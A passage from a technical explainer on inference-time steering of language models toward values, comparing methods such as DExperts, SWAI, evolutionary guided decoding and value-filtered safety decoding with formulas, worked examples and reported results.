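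The personalised tasks are more like steering toward a human value, because they require a way of speaking that the model does not use by default. The principles include acting as a rigorous researcher, a decisive manager, a charming poet or a witty talk-show host. Zhu and colleagues compared OPAD with plain prompting on several models, using Llama 3 70B as a cheaper judge.

| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness: won / lost | Roles: won / lost |
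| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.5% / 27.5% | 56.0% / 7.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8% / 25.3% | 46.5% / 15.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.5% / 27.3% | 39.5% / 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.8% / 14.0% | 40.8% / 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0% / 7.3% | 24.5% / 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% / 16.5% | 35.0% / 15.0% |

For roles, the lead over prompting shrinks from 48.5 points on the smallest Vicuna to 27 on the largest, and it is 20 points on Llama 3.1 8B. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama 3.1 8B gains almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues think the lead shrinks because larger models follow instructions better, which leaves less for the contrast to add. All of these models are small or old by current standards, and if the trend continues, the benefit would be smaller on today's strongest models.

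The large wins on roles also reflect the judging criterion. The judge was instructed to pick the answer that better fitted the role, with no mention of whether it was correct or useful. Guidance with $s$ above zero exaggerates the role, and an exaggerated poet would win such a comparison. Zhu and colleagues warn that strict adherence to a principle can make the output formulaic or rigid. The same criterion applied to self-direction would reward an answer that urged independence in every sentence, even if the person asking about the family business needed to hear about the debts.

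## Using trained experts, word statistics or learned scores instead of prompts

Contrasting two prompts amplifies only the difference the prompts already make. If a model prompted to answer "as someone who values tradition" produces a caricature, steering exaggerates it further. An operator can instead take the steering signal from models trained on text that expresses the value, from counts of the words in such text, or from a learned score for answers. Unlike prompting, each of these needs labelled data or another trained model.

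### Expert and anti-expert models

DExperts, a method from 2021, replaces the two prompts with two trained models. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, describe how it works. An expert learns from text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert learns from text with the undesired one. The difference between their predictions then shifts the base model's:

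$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y) + s\left(\log p_+(y) - \log p_-(y)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the base model, $p_+$ the expert, $p_-$ the anti-expert and $s$ the steering strength. In the family-business example, suppose the expert produces the self-direction distribution and the anti-expert the tradition distribution. At $s = 1$, the probabilities of "follow", "honour" and "consider" change from (0.22, 0.38, 0.40) to (0.70, 0.05, 0.25). DExperts adjusts only the tokens that pass the base model's filter, which acts as a plausibility mask.

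The operator needs two collections of text, enough computing power to train two models, and the base model's logits at every step. All three models must share a vocabulary, because the formula adds their scores for each token. Generating a token requires running each model once, although the two trained models can be much smaller than the base model.

Proxy tuning, from 2024, needs only one round of training. It fine-tunes a small model as the expert and uses the original version as the anti-expert, so the difference between their logits reflects what fine-tuning changed. Adding that difference to a larger model's logits imitates fine-tuning that model.

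*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses only two models, taken from before and after the same training. The expert has gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. The anti-expert is the same model just before DPO. At each step the program takes the token with the highest ratio $p_+/p_-$ among tokens that the expert makes at least a tenth as likely as its top token. This is the rule of *Contrastive Decoding* with a different pair of models, and the choice of pair greatly affects the results. The table below gives average scores from reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. The expert is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model throughout.

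| Anti-expert | Argilla | Skywork | Nectar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary greedy decoding) | 2.55 | 13.64 | 2.12 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | 2.79 | 13.08 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 2.46 | 10.88 | 2.51 |
| The same model before DPO | 5.90 | 19.27 | 3.70 |

Subtracting a smaller, generic chat model as the anti-expert helped a little on Nectar and lowered the score on Skywork. On Argilla, the 1B model helped slightly and the 3B model did not. A generic chat model differs from the expert in size, training data and style, and subtracting it amplifies all of these differences. The expert and the anti-expert should therefore differ only in the value, as a pair of prompts should.

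Alignment-aware decoding did less well with human raters than on reward-model scores. Forty people made 502 comparisons of answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. They preferred alignment-aware decoding to the better of two sampled answers 73.5% of the time, but preferred it to ordinary greedy decoding from the expert only 58.7% of the time. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the four baselines, the 58.7% figure rests on about 125 judgments, with a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points. The target was also general human preference, which is much broader than a single value.

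### Switching between models

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that chooses among models instead of adding up their scores. The method starts with a reference model, a reward model for the target, and several models already trained for different purposes. It then generates each token in three steps.

1. Every model proposes ten candidate tokens.
2. For each candidate, the program estimates the reward the finished answer would earn if the proposing model wrote the rest. It subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence between that model and the reference model.
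3. The program appends the candidate with the highest total, and all the models continue from the new text.

The estimate in step 2 is a simplification, since a different model may well write the next token. Chakraborty and colleagues call it a crude proxy for planning the whole sequence of switches, which would be infeasible. Even the proxy can take a lot of computation. Two models propose 20 candidates per token, so estimating each reward by writing out the rest of the answer would take 20 continuations per token. The paper reports no running times.

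The tests used seven combinations of models, most with about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Collab won or tied 55% to 72% of comparisons against a single model with reward-guided decoding. Against best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, it won or tied exactly 50% in one combination, so it cannot have won more often than it lost there.

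Collab's results depend on which models are in its pool. Switching between two similar models gave poor results, and the theoretical bound on lost reward grows with the gap between the target reward and the reward of the closest model in the pool. Collab can't switch to a model that favours tradition if nobody has trained one. Switching also doesn't guarantee a compromise. In one published example, a user asks about legal ways to try a hallucinogen with a shaman. A model trained to be helpful mentions retreats in South America, and a model trained to be harmless declines to name any. Collab's answer warns that the drugs are illegal in the United States and doesn't mention the retreats.

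### Counting words

SWAI, An and colleagues' own method, needs no second model. It starts from texts with labels and counts how often each token appears in the target texts and in all the others. Let $n_y$ be the count of token $y$ in the target texts and $N$ their total number of tokens, and let $m_y$ and $M$ be the same figures for the other texts. SWAI computes

$$\ell(y) = \log\frac{n_y}{N - n_y} - \log\frac{m_y}{M - m_y}, \qquad z(y) = \frac{\ell(y)}{\sqrt{1/n_y + 1/m_y}}$$

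after adding a small amount to every count to avoid zeros. The log-odds difference $\ell(y)$ is positive for tokens typical of the target texts. Dividing by its standard error penalises rare tokens. For example, suppose "customs" appears 40 times in 10,000 tokens about tradition and 10 times in 10,000 other tokens. Its $z$ is about 3.9. With counts of 4 and 1, the ratio would be the same but $z$ would be only 1.2.

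During generation, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens, ranks them by $z$ and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. This multiplies the odds of a boosted token against an unboosted one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If "follow" got the boost but "honour" and "consider" did not, its probability would rise from 0.22 to 0.56. Once someone has labelled the texts, steering adds almost no computation because it only requires a table lookup.

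Half the candidates are boosted, however weak their scores are. In the politeness experiments, 28% to 36% of the boosted tokens were missing from the table, so there was no evidence for or against them.

An and colleagues tested the method on reading level, politeness and toxicity, with GPT-4o judging whether each text matched its target.

| Target and model | Prompt | DExperts | SWAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
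| Reading level, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 35.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level, Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 15.6% | 71.1% |
| Politeness, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Politeness, Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Toxicity | 50.3% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

These figures are weak evidence that SWAI beats a good prompt. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and 37% is close to chance for three reading levels. DExperts is a better comparison on politeness and toxicity, where it came within 1 to 8 points of SWAI. On politeness with the larger model, its text was also more fluent, as measured by perplexity (15.6 against SWAI's 25.9; lower is better). Three human annotators recognised the intended reading level of SWAI's texts 71% of the time on average, below GPT-4o's 84.5% but far above chance.

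Accuracy depends on which scores the tokens receive. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy fell by 25 to 46 points. Using the table for advanced text to steer toward elementary text lowered accuracy on elementary text from 91.7% to 9.5%. The size of the boost also matters, since adding 1.0 instead of 1.5 lowered accuracy on reading level to 64.7%.

I expect word counts to work much less well for most human values than for politeness. Politeness shows in individual words, with "Thanks", "help" and "please" among the highest-scoring polite tokens, but a value often shows in what a whole sentence recommends. "Follow" favours self-direction in "follow your own plans" and tradition in "follow your father's wishes", but SWAI gives it the same score in both. Counts also don't separate a subject from an attitude toward it. The 50 tokens most typical of toxic text include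 "her", "black" and "women" because toxic text often mentions these groups. A table built from essays on tradition could boost "church" and "family" even in an answer that argues against both.

### Scoring whole answers

A learned score can take the whole answer into account. Suppose a reward model gives each finished answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ for how well it expresses the value. The objective has the same form as OPAD's, except that the distribution $q$ covers whole answers and must stay close to the base model $p$:

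$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

To solve this, define $p^*(y) = p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$, where $Z$ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $r(y) = \beta \log \left(p^*(y)/p(y)\right) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = p^*$, so the best distribution is

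$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the score is the log-ratio $\log\left(p(y \mid v)/p(y)\right)$ and $\beta = 1/g$, this is the tilting formula applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

Tilting whole answers and tilting each token give different results, even when answers have only two tokens. Suppose the first token is a or b, each with probability 0.5 in both the base and value-conditioned distributions. The second token is c or d. After a, the probabilities of c and d are (0.5, 0.5) in the base distribution and (0.9, 0.1) in the value-conditioned one. After b, they are (0.5, 0.5) in both distributions.

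At $g = 2$, whole-answer tilting multiplies the base probability of each answer by the square of its ratio. The answer "ac" has a base probability of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, so its weight is 0.25 × 3.24 = 0.81. The other weights are 0.01 for "ad" and 0.25 each for "bc" and "bd". Answers that begin with "a" therefore have 0.82 of the total weight of 1.32, or 62%. Token tilting leaves "a" at 50% because the two distributions are the same at the first token.

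| Answer | Base | Under the value | Token tilting, g = 2 | Whole-answer tilting, g = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ac | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.494 | 0.614 |
| ad | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| bc | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.189 |
| bd | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.189 |

Token a expresses nothing by itself, but the answer can express the value strongly after it. Real answers have openings like this. "Think about" may be equally common among people who value independence and people who don't, yet be easier to follow with advice about independence than "Ask a lawyer" is. Token tilting does not upweight such an opening. At $g = 1$ the problem disappears because both procedures return the value-conditioned distribution.

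### Why the exact rule must look ahead

To get the exact probability of the next token, add up the weights of all the answers that could follow it. This gives

$$p^*(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \propto p(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})\; e^{V/\beta}, \qquad V = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over the ways the base model might finish the answer after that token. The rule has the same form as before, but a value function $V$ has replaced the score. In the example, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is (3.24 + 0.04)/2 = 1.64 after a and 1 after b, and 1.64/2.64 is again 62%.

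A real answer has too many possible endings to add up, so practical methods estimate $V$. FUDGE (2021) trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one would have the desired attribute. Controlled decoding (2023) trained a model to predict the final score from unfinished answers written by the base model. A cruder method, ARGS, applies a reward model for finished answers directly to unfinished ones.

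Predicting the average score instead of computing $V$ can reverse the steering. In the example, the score is the log-ratio, which is 0.59 for "ac", −1.61 for "ad" and 0 for the rest. The base model writes c and d equally often after a, so the average score is −0.51 after a, compared with 0 after b. With these averages in the rule at $g = 2$, the answer would begin with a only 26% of the time. This happens because the average gives full weight to "ad", which steering would almost always avoid at the next step.

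### Evolutionary Guided Decoding

In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the main weakness of earlier value functions is that they are trained on the base model's answers but have to score the steered model's. They address this by training the value function in rounds.

1. Generate four answers to each prompt with the base model.
2. Score every finished answer with a reward model.
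3. Train a small language model to predict the final score from each unfinished portion of the answer.
4. Use its predictions to steer the base model, generate new answers and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Two rounds captured most of the benefit. In the two-token example, a perfect value function from the second round would average over steered answers, in which c almost always follows a. The average score after a would be 0.56, and 75% of answers would begin with a. Retraining corrects the direction but overshoots the exact 62%, because the average leaves out the KL penalty for steering the second token.

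Liu and colleagues used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 1-billion-parameter value function. Their main comparison used a beam search that repeatedly extends several partial answers and keeps those with the highest predicted scores. This search ignores the KL penalty, so it looks for high-scoring answers instead of sampling from the tilted distribution.

| Method | Summaries: reward | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: GPT-4 win rate over base |
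| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 | Not given |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | About 2.7 | 64.9% |
| VAS (another learned value function) | 4.15 | About 2.7 | 68.5% |
| Evolutionary, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 | Not given |
| Evolutionary, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 | 77.5% |

The second round added 0.3 to the dialogue score but only 0.05 to the summary score. Fine-tuning the dialogue model with DPO gave a win rate of 72.5% and took twice as much training computation as the two rounds. FUDGE and VAS took an eighth as much as the two rounds. The reward columns come from the same reward model that supplied the training scores, so the GPT-4 win rate is more independent evidence.

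Safety was the most specific target. On 200 prompts designed to get past safeguards, steering raised an "uncensored" Llama 3's share of safe responses from 65.3% to 86.2%. A value function trained on that model's responses worked better than one trained on the standard model's, even for steering the standard model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's more varied responses made better training data.

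One dialogue example illustrates something close to Schwartz's value of conformity. A user asks how to leave work early without getting caught. The unsteered model's response suggests a way to appear to be at work, while the steered model's response urges the user to follow the workplace rules, then adds advice about stress, which the user never mentioned.

Steering at every token requires the value function to make a prediction for each of the 20 most likely candidates. Using it only at every second token made generation 1.8 times faster for summaries, and using it only at every fourth token made generation 4.4 times faster for dialogue, with similar rewards. A trained value function can also steer models other than the one it was trained on. One trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers improved the scores of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters by about as much as it improved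 the 3-billion-parameter model's scores.

Step 2 would be the hard part for a human value. Reward models for general preference are widely available, but training one for self-direction would require many reliably labeled answers, and steering toward high scores would also steer toward any bias in them.

### Sampling many answers in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo sampling can approximate whole-answer tilting without training a value function. The program writes many partial answers in parallel, gives each a weight based on its score so far, and occasionally resamples them, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

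In the two-token example, half the partial answers begin with "a". After the second token, "ac" gets a weight of 3.24, "ad" gets 0.04, and "bc" and "bd" each get 1. Answers that begin with "a" have an average weight of 1.64, so they make up about 62% of the answers after resampling. The program uses the second token to correct the share of answers that begin with "a", which token tilting cannot do.

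This works reliably only with many partial answers, because with few the program may drop a promising one before its advantage appears. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds lookahead, in which the program writes trial continuations and uses their scores to estimate how well a partial answer will turn out. The program runs 16 partial answers at once and uses lookahead only on weak duplicates. It proposes replacements for these and compares two trial continuations of each version.

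With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling solved 33% of the HumanEval programming problems. Sequential Monte Carlo without lookahead solved 79%, and the full method solved 88%. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, the figures were 50%, 71% and 79%. Unlike the simpler version, the full method also revises weak duplicates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lookahead. The full method also uses different target distributions for resampling and revision, so it no longer guarantees samples from one exact tilted distribution.

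The method requires a lot of computation. On 82 of the programming problems, accuracy reached 94% with about 144,000 generated tokens per problem, whereas a single answer could have at most 3,072. The scores were also unusually good because they came from running unit tests on the code and from models trained to check reasoning. No comparable test exists for whether a partial answer expresses tradition, and a poor score would make the program drop the wrong partial answers.

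### Which source suits which job

| Source of the signal | What the operator needs | Extra work during generation | When it suits the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two prompts | The model's next-token probabilities | One more run of the model per token | The model already responds well to a description of the value |
| Expert and anti-expert | Example texts or preference pairs, training, a shared vocabulary | One or two more model runs per token | Examples convey the value better than a description does |
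| Collab | Several trained models, a reference model and a reward model | Reward estimates for every candidate token | Somebody has already trained a model close to the target |
| SWAI | Labelled texts and the model's logits | A table lookup | The target shows in individual words, as politeness does |
| Evolutionary Guided Decoding | A reward model, sampled answers and training | Value predictions for the likeliest tokens, or for blocks of text | Early words matter, and many future answers will repay the training |
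| Sequential Monte Carlo | A score that works on unfinished answers | Many parallel answers, plus trial continuations for lookahead | The score is reliable and quality matters more than speed |

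## Choosing how strongly and at which tokens to intervene

With any steering signal, an operator must decide how far to move the probabilities and whether to move them at every token. A poor choice can undo the benefit. For example, OPAD won most of its role-playing comparisons at one strength but lost more than it won at four times that strength.

### What strength buys

In the family-business example, raising the steering strength $g$ makes "follow" more likely, but it also moves the distribution further from the base distribution. The table gives the size of this shift as KL divergence in nats (natural-log units).

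| g | Probability of "follow" | KL divergence from the base (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.02 |

Raising $g$ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.14 to the probability of "follow" and 0.08 nats to the divergence. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds the same 0.14 to the probability but 0.32 nats to the divergence. Near zero, the probability rises in proportion to $g$ while the divergence rises with $g^2$, so weak steering adds little divergence for the probability gained. At $g = 0.1$ the divergence is only 0.004 nats.

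The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so a small shift at every token adds up. KL divergence measures how far the steered model departs from the base model, but not whether its answers get worse. Replacing "honour" with "follow", as the operator wanted, can add as much divergence as introducing a grammatical error. The effect of steering on quality therefore has to be measured separately.

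### The alignment-helpfulness trade-off

In their 2024 paper on steering, Wolf and colleagues derive a trade-off of the same shape. Their theory concerns activation steering, with a vector of size $r$ added to the model's hidden layers. They score each answer +1 if it shows the desired behaviour and −1 if it doesn't, and write $B$ for the average score. Helpfulness is the probability $P$ of a correct answer to a question that has one. $B_0$ and $P_0$ are the values without steering. The two results are

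$$B \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda r + \text{arctanh}\, B_0), \qquad P \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta r)^2\right)}$$

The bound on behaviour assumes that a flat boundary separates the last-layer representations of good and bad answers, and that steering pushes across it with margin $\Delta$. The factor $\lambda$ converts $r$ into the size of the change at the last layer. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flattens out at +1 for large positive inputs.

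The bound on helpfulness assumes that, for questions unrelated to the behaviour, steering adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the logits of the $T$ most likely answers. The remaining answers have total probability $\epsilon$. $\beta$ depends on the question, and $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) measures how loose the bound is. The bound holds with probability $1 - 2/T$, or 80% for $T = 10$.

The table below uses $B_0 = -0.5$, $P_0 = 0.9$ and 0.5 for both $\Delta\lambda$ and $\lambda\sigma\beta$, which is within the ranges that fitted their measurements. It sets $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, which makes the second bound as tight as possible.

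| Vector size r | Behaviour score is at least | Probability of a correct answer is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Behaviour improves quickly at first while helpfulness barely falls, and strengths beyond about 5 bring little further gain. However, the second bound is only an upper limit on helpfulness, which could fall well below it at any strength. The bound therefore shows that strong steering must do harm, but not that weak steering is safe.

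The experiments support weak steering. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B toward harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version toward harmful and racist ones. A vector of size 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the behaviour score in every case, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell only modestly. Performance on programming problems also peaked near zero steering and fell along a similar curve.

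As the three-token example shows, the gain from token reweighting also grows linearly with strength and the harm quadratically, but the assumption of random noise fits token reweighting less well than activation steering. Activation steering adds the same vector whatever the question, whereas a contrast between two prompts should mostly vanish on an arithmetic question, because the model would predict nearly the same digits under both prompts.

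### Filtering tokens by where they lead

Even gentle steering can cause problems if it is applied at every token. If each token has a 1% chance of being changed needlessly, independently of the others, the probability of at least one needless change in a 200-token answer is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, control this error for whole answers. Their value function $V$ is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model writes the rest. At each step, the method excludes every token that would bring $V$ below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the others. The plausibility mask, by contrast, excludes tokens because they are unlikely.

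For example, suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and lead to safe answers 95%, 90% and 20% of the time. With $c = 0.3$, the filter gives 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Tilting by $e^{2V}$ instead gives about 0.61, 0.33 and 0.05, which changes the odds between the two safe tokens and leaves the unsafe one with some probability. If every token passes, the filter leaves the probabilities unchanged.

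A needless intervention occurs when $V$ dips below $c$ in an answer that would have turned out safe. Einbinder and colleagues bound the probability of this using the odds that the answer will be unsafe, $(1-V)/V$, divided by their starting value. By Bayes' rule, this quantity is the likelihood of the text so far among unsafe answers divided by its likelihood among safe ones. Among safe answers it starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its current value. Ville's inequality says that such a process has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$. If $p$ is the probability that the base model answers a prompt safely, it follows that

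$$P(V \text{ ever falls below } c \mid \text{safe answer}) \le \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, the bound is 4.8% for the whole answer, however long it is. Across many prompts, the last factor is averaged over the safe answers.

The exact $V$ is unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate it from the model's hidden states. Estimation errors break the proof, and they restore the guarantee by choosing $c$ on held-out data:

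1. Generate answers to 1,000 held-out prompts and keep the safe ones.
2. Record the lowest estimated value that each safe answer reaches.
3. Choose the highest $c$ that would disturb no more than the permitted share $\alpha$ of them, with a small correction for the size of the sample.

With 860 safe answers and $\alpha = 5\%$, at most 42 may fall below $c$. A poor estimator lowers the threshold and weakens protection, but it doesn't increase needless interventions. The guarantee requires future prompts and answers to resemble the held-out ones.

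The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B with three sets of safety prompts: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. A Llama model judged the answers. On HH-RLHF, the base model's answers were harmless 84% of the time.

| Permitted needless interventions (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
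| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At the strictest setting, the filter did not measurably improve safety. It still changed about 17% of answers. If the limit held, safe answers made up at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so most of the changed answers would have been unsafe without the filter, and it seems often to have replaced one unsafe answer with another. This can happen when the threshold is low, because a token passes even if the answer is more likely than not to end up unsafe. Safety clearly improved only when $\alpha$ was 25% or more. Part of the fall in helpfulness was intended, because the judge counted every refusal as unhelpful, even a refusal to help with a crime.

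The pattern was similar on BeaverTails, where harmlessness rose from 86% without the filter to 86.5% at $\alpha = 5\%$ and 92.5% at 65%. The filter's answers stayed closer to the base model's than those of three methods that tilt or rank tokens using the same value estimates. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was comparable to or better than theirs on two datasets and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

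Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a filter tolerates errors in $V$ better than a tilt does, because only errors near the threshold matter. When they added noise to the estimates, the filter gave harmless answers more often than a tilting method in 14 of 15 settings. But the filter already led without noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the heaviest noise cut the filter's harmless rate from 93.5% to 87.5%, while the tilting method's rate stayed at 79.5%. The experiment therefore supports the filter's higher baseline more clearly than its robustness to noise.

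This kind of filter suits a standard that the model already usually meets. Suppose only 10% of the model's answers express tradition. With $c = 0.3$, the bound becomes 386%, which rules out nothing, and the average answer starts below the threshold before the model has written a word. An operator who wants more of this model's answers to express tradition needs a method that raises probabilities.

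### Steering where the model is uncertain

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, keep the tilt but apply it only at some tokens. Their method, sparse inference-time alignment (SIA), computes the entropy of the base distribution at each step:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

If the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold, SIA multiplies the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ comes from a trained value function and $\beta$ sets the strength. Otherwise it samples from the base distribution. A threshold close to 1.0 worked best across models and targets. The choice between "follow", "honour" and "consider" has an entropy of 1.07, slightly above this threshold, so SIA would steer it. SIA would not change a distribution of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which has an entropy of 0.15.

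Hu and colleagues also tried choosing which tokens to steer at random, by position, and by how far back the model's attention reached. Choosing by entropy worked best overall. Steering only the opening tokens did almost as well on harmful requests when they steered few tokens, but helped less on ordinary instructions. The tokens selected by entropy were mostly early ones for harmful requests and were spread more evenly for ordinary instructions.

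Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. GPT-4o rated answers to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions from 1 to 10. The models were pretrained but had not been trained to follow instructions.

| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Every token steered | SIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3 4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
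| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Sparse steering kept nearly all the safety gain, but it was much better than steering every token only for Qwen3 4B on ordinary instructions. The stronger reasons to use it are that it tolerates higher steering strengths and takes less computation. When Hu and colleagues steered every token, raising the strength $\beta$ made the Qwen models' answers to ordinary instructions worse. When they steered fewer tokens, the models benefited from higher strengths.

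Scoring ten candidates at every token takes about ten extra model runs per token if the value function is as large as the base model. Steering only 20% of tokens cuts this to an average of two, and it matched the quality of generating eight answers and keeping the best. Hu and colleagues call this a fourfold reduction, but counting the base model's own run makes it three runs against eight, or about 2.7-fold. In a timed test, SIA combined with best-of-N sampling matched the quality of best-of-N alone 5.5 to 18.9 times faster, but used about twice the memory.

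Hu and colleagues also train their value function differently. The usual method, which Liu and colleagues used, requires every prediction in an answer to match the final score, while Hu and colleagues require only the average prediction to match it. Given enough data, the usual method recovers the expected final score at each point, a guarantee the new method lacks. In practice, though, the usual method's predictions barely changed after the first few tokens, so they gave little help in choosing between candidates. With every token steered, the new training raised Qwen3 1.7B's reward score on ordinary instructions from 3.13 to 5.53.

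Entropy is an unreliable way to choose which tokens to change when steering toward human values. It can be high where the model is choosing between two synonyms and low where it is making a recommendation. If the model gives "follow" a probability of 0.97, an operator steering toward tradition may want to change that token, but the entropy rule would skip it because its entropy is low. The divergence between the base and value-conditioned distributions would be a more direct signal, since it is large only where the value changes the model's predictions.

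### Adapting the strength to the question

Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, measure that divergence, but they use it to set the temperature. The steering strength comes from a judge. The model first writes a draft, and GPT-4.1 gives it a score $S$ of up to 100 for how well it fits the user's intent. The method then computes

$$a = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{1-100/S}} - \frac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \text{score}(y) = \log p_+(y) + k a \left(\log p_+(y) - \log p_-(y)\right)$$

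The two branches, one with the instruction and one without, are the same as OPAD's, and $k$ is a fixed multiplier. This is classifier-free guidance with a different strength for each question. A draft that scores 100 gets $a = 0$, so only the instruction steers the model. Scores of 80, 50 and 20 give $a = 0.12$, $0.46$ and $0.96$.

At each token, SDA also divides these scores by a temperature $T = T_0 \times 0.5^{D/\sigma}$, where $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the two branches, and $\sigma$ sets the sensitivity. When $D = \sigma$, the temperature is half of $T_0$, which doubles the effect of the contrast on the log-odds but also squares the odds between tokens unrelated to the instruction.

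Xia and Deng tested eight models and report average gains of 64.4% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness. These are wins minus losses against the unsteered model, as a share of all comparisons. They calculated every result with and without answers they judged to be gibberish, and each gain above comes from whichever version was higher. With all answers included, the gains in helpfulness and honesty were 61.2% and 28.4%. The comparisons combine the effects of the instruction, the contrast and the temperature. Xia and Deng used GPT-4.1's preferences both to set the steering strength and to judge the final answers.

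### Penalising the shift in the output

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the strength of the intervention with a penalty. The method adds a vector $u_t$ to the hidden state just before the logits at each position $t$, so it changes the logits directly. For each prompt, it samples several answers, scores them with a reward function, adjusts the vectors to increase the reward, and repeats.

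Two vectors of the same length can affect the output very differently, so penalising length is a poor way to limit the change in output. Entesari and colleagues use a quadratic penalty that approximates KL divergence. For a small vector, the divergence at one token position is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each candidate token weighted by its probability under the base model. A vector that raises every logit equally incurs no penalty because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

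The approximation holds only for weak steering. In the three-token example, tilting changes the log-scores by $g$ times the log-ratios, whose variance is 0.72, so the formula predicts a divergence of $0.36g^2$. This is accurate at $g = 0.1$, but at $g = 1$ it gives 0.36 instead of 0.28, and at $g = 2$ it gives 1.44, about twice the true divergence. Entesari and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to small vectors.

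The experiments tested four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters on preference and programming tasks, none of which targeted a human value. In six of seven combinations of model and task, the method's best answers had the highest average reward, and its diversity and coherence were comparable to those of best-of-N sampling. Because this score counts only the best answer found during the search, it is weaker evidence about the steered model's typical answers.

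### A tuning procedure

No published value of $g$, $\beta$ or $c$ transfers safely to a new model and target. An operator can find a setting as follows.

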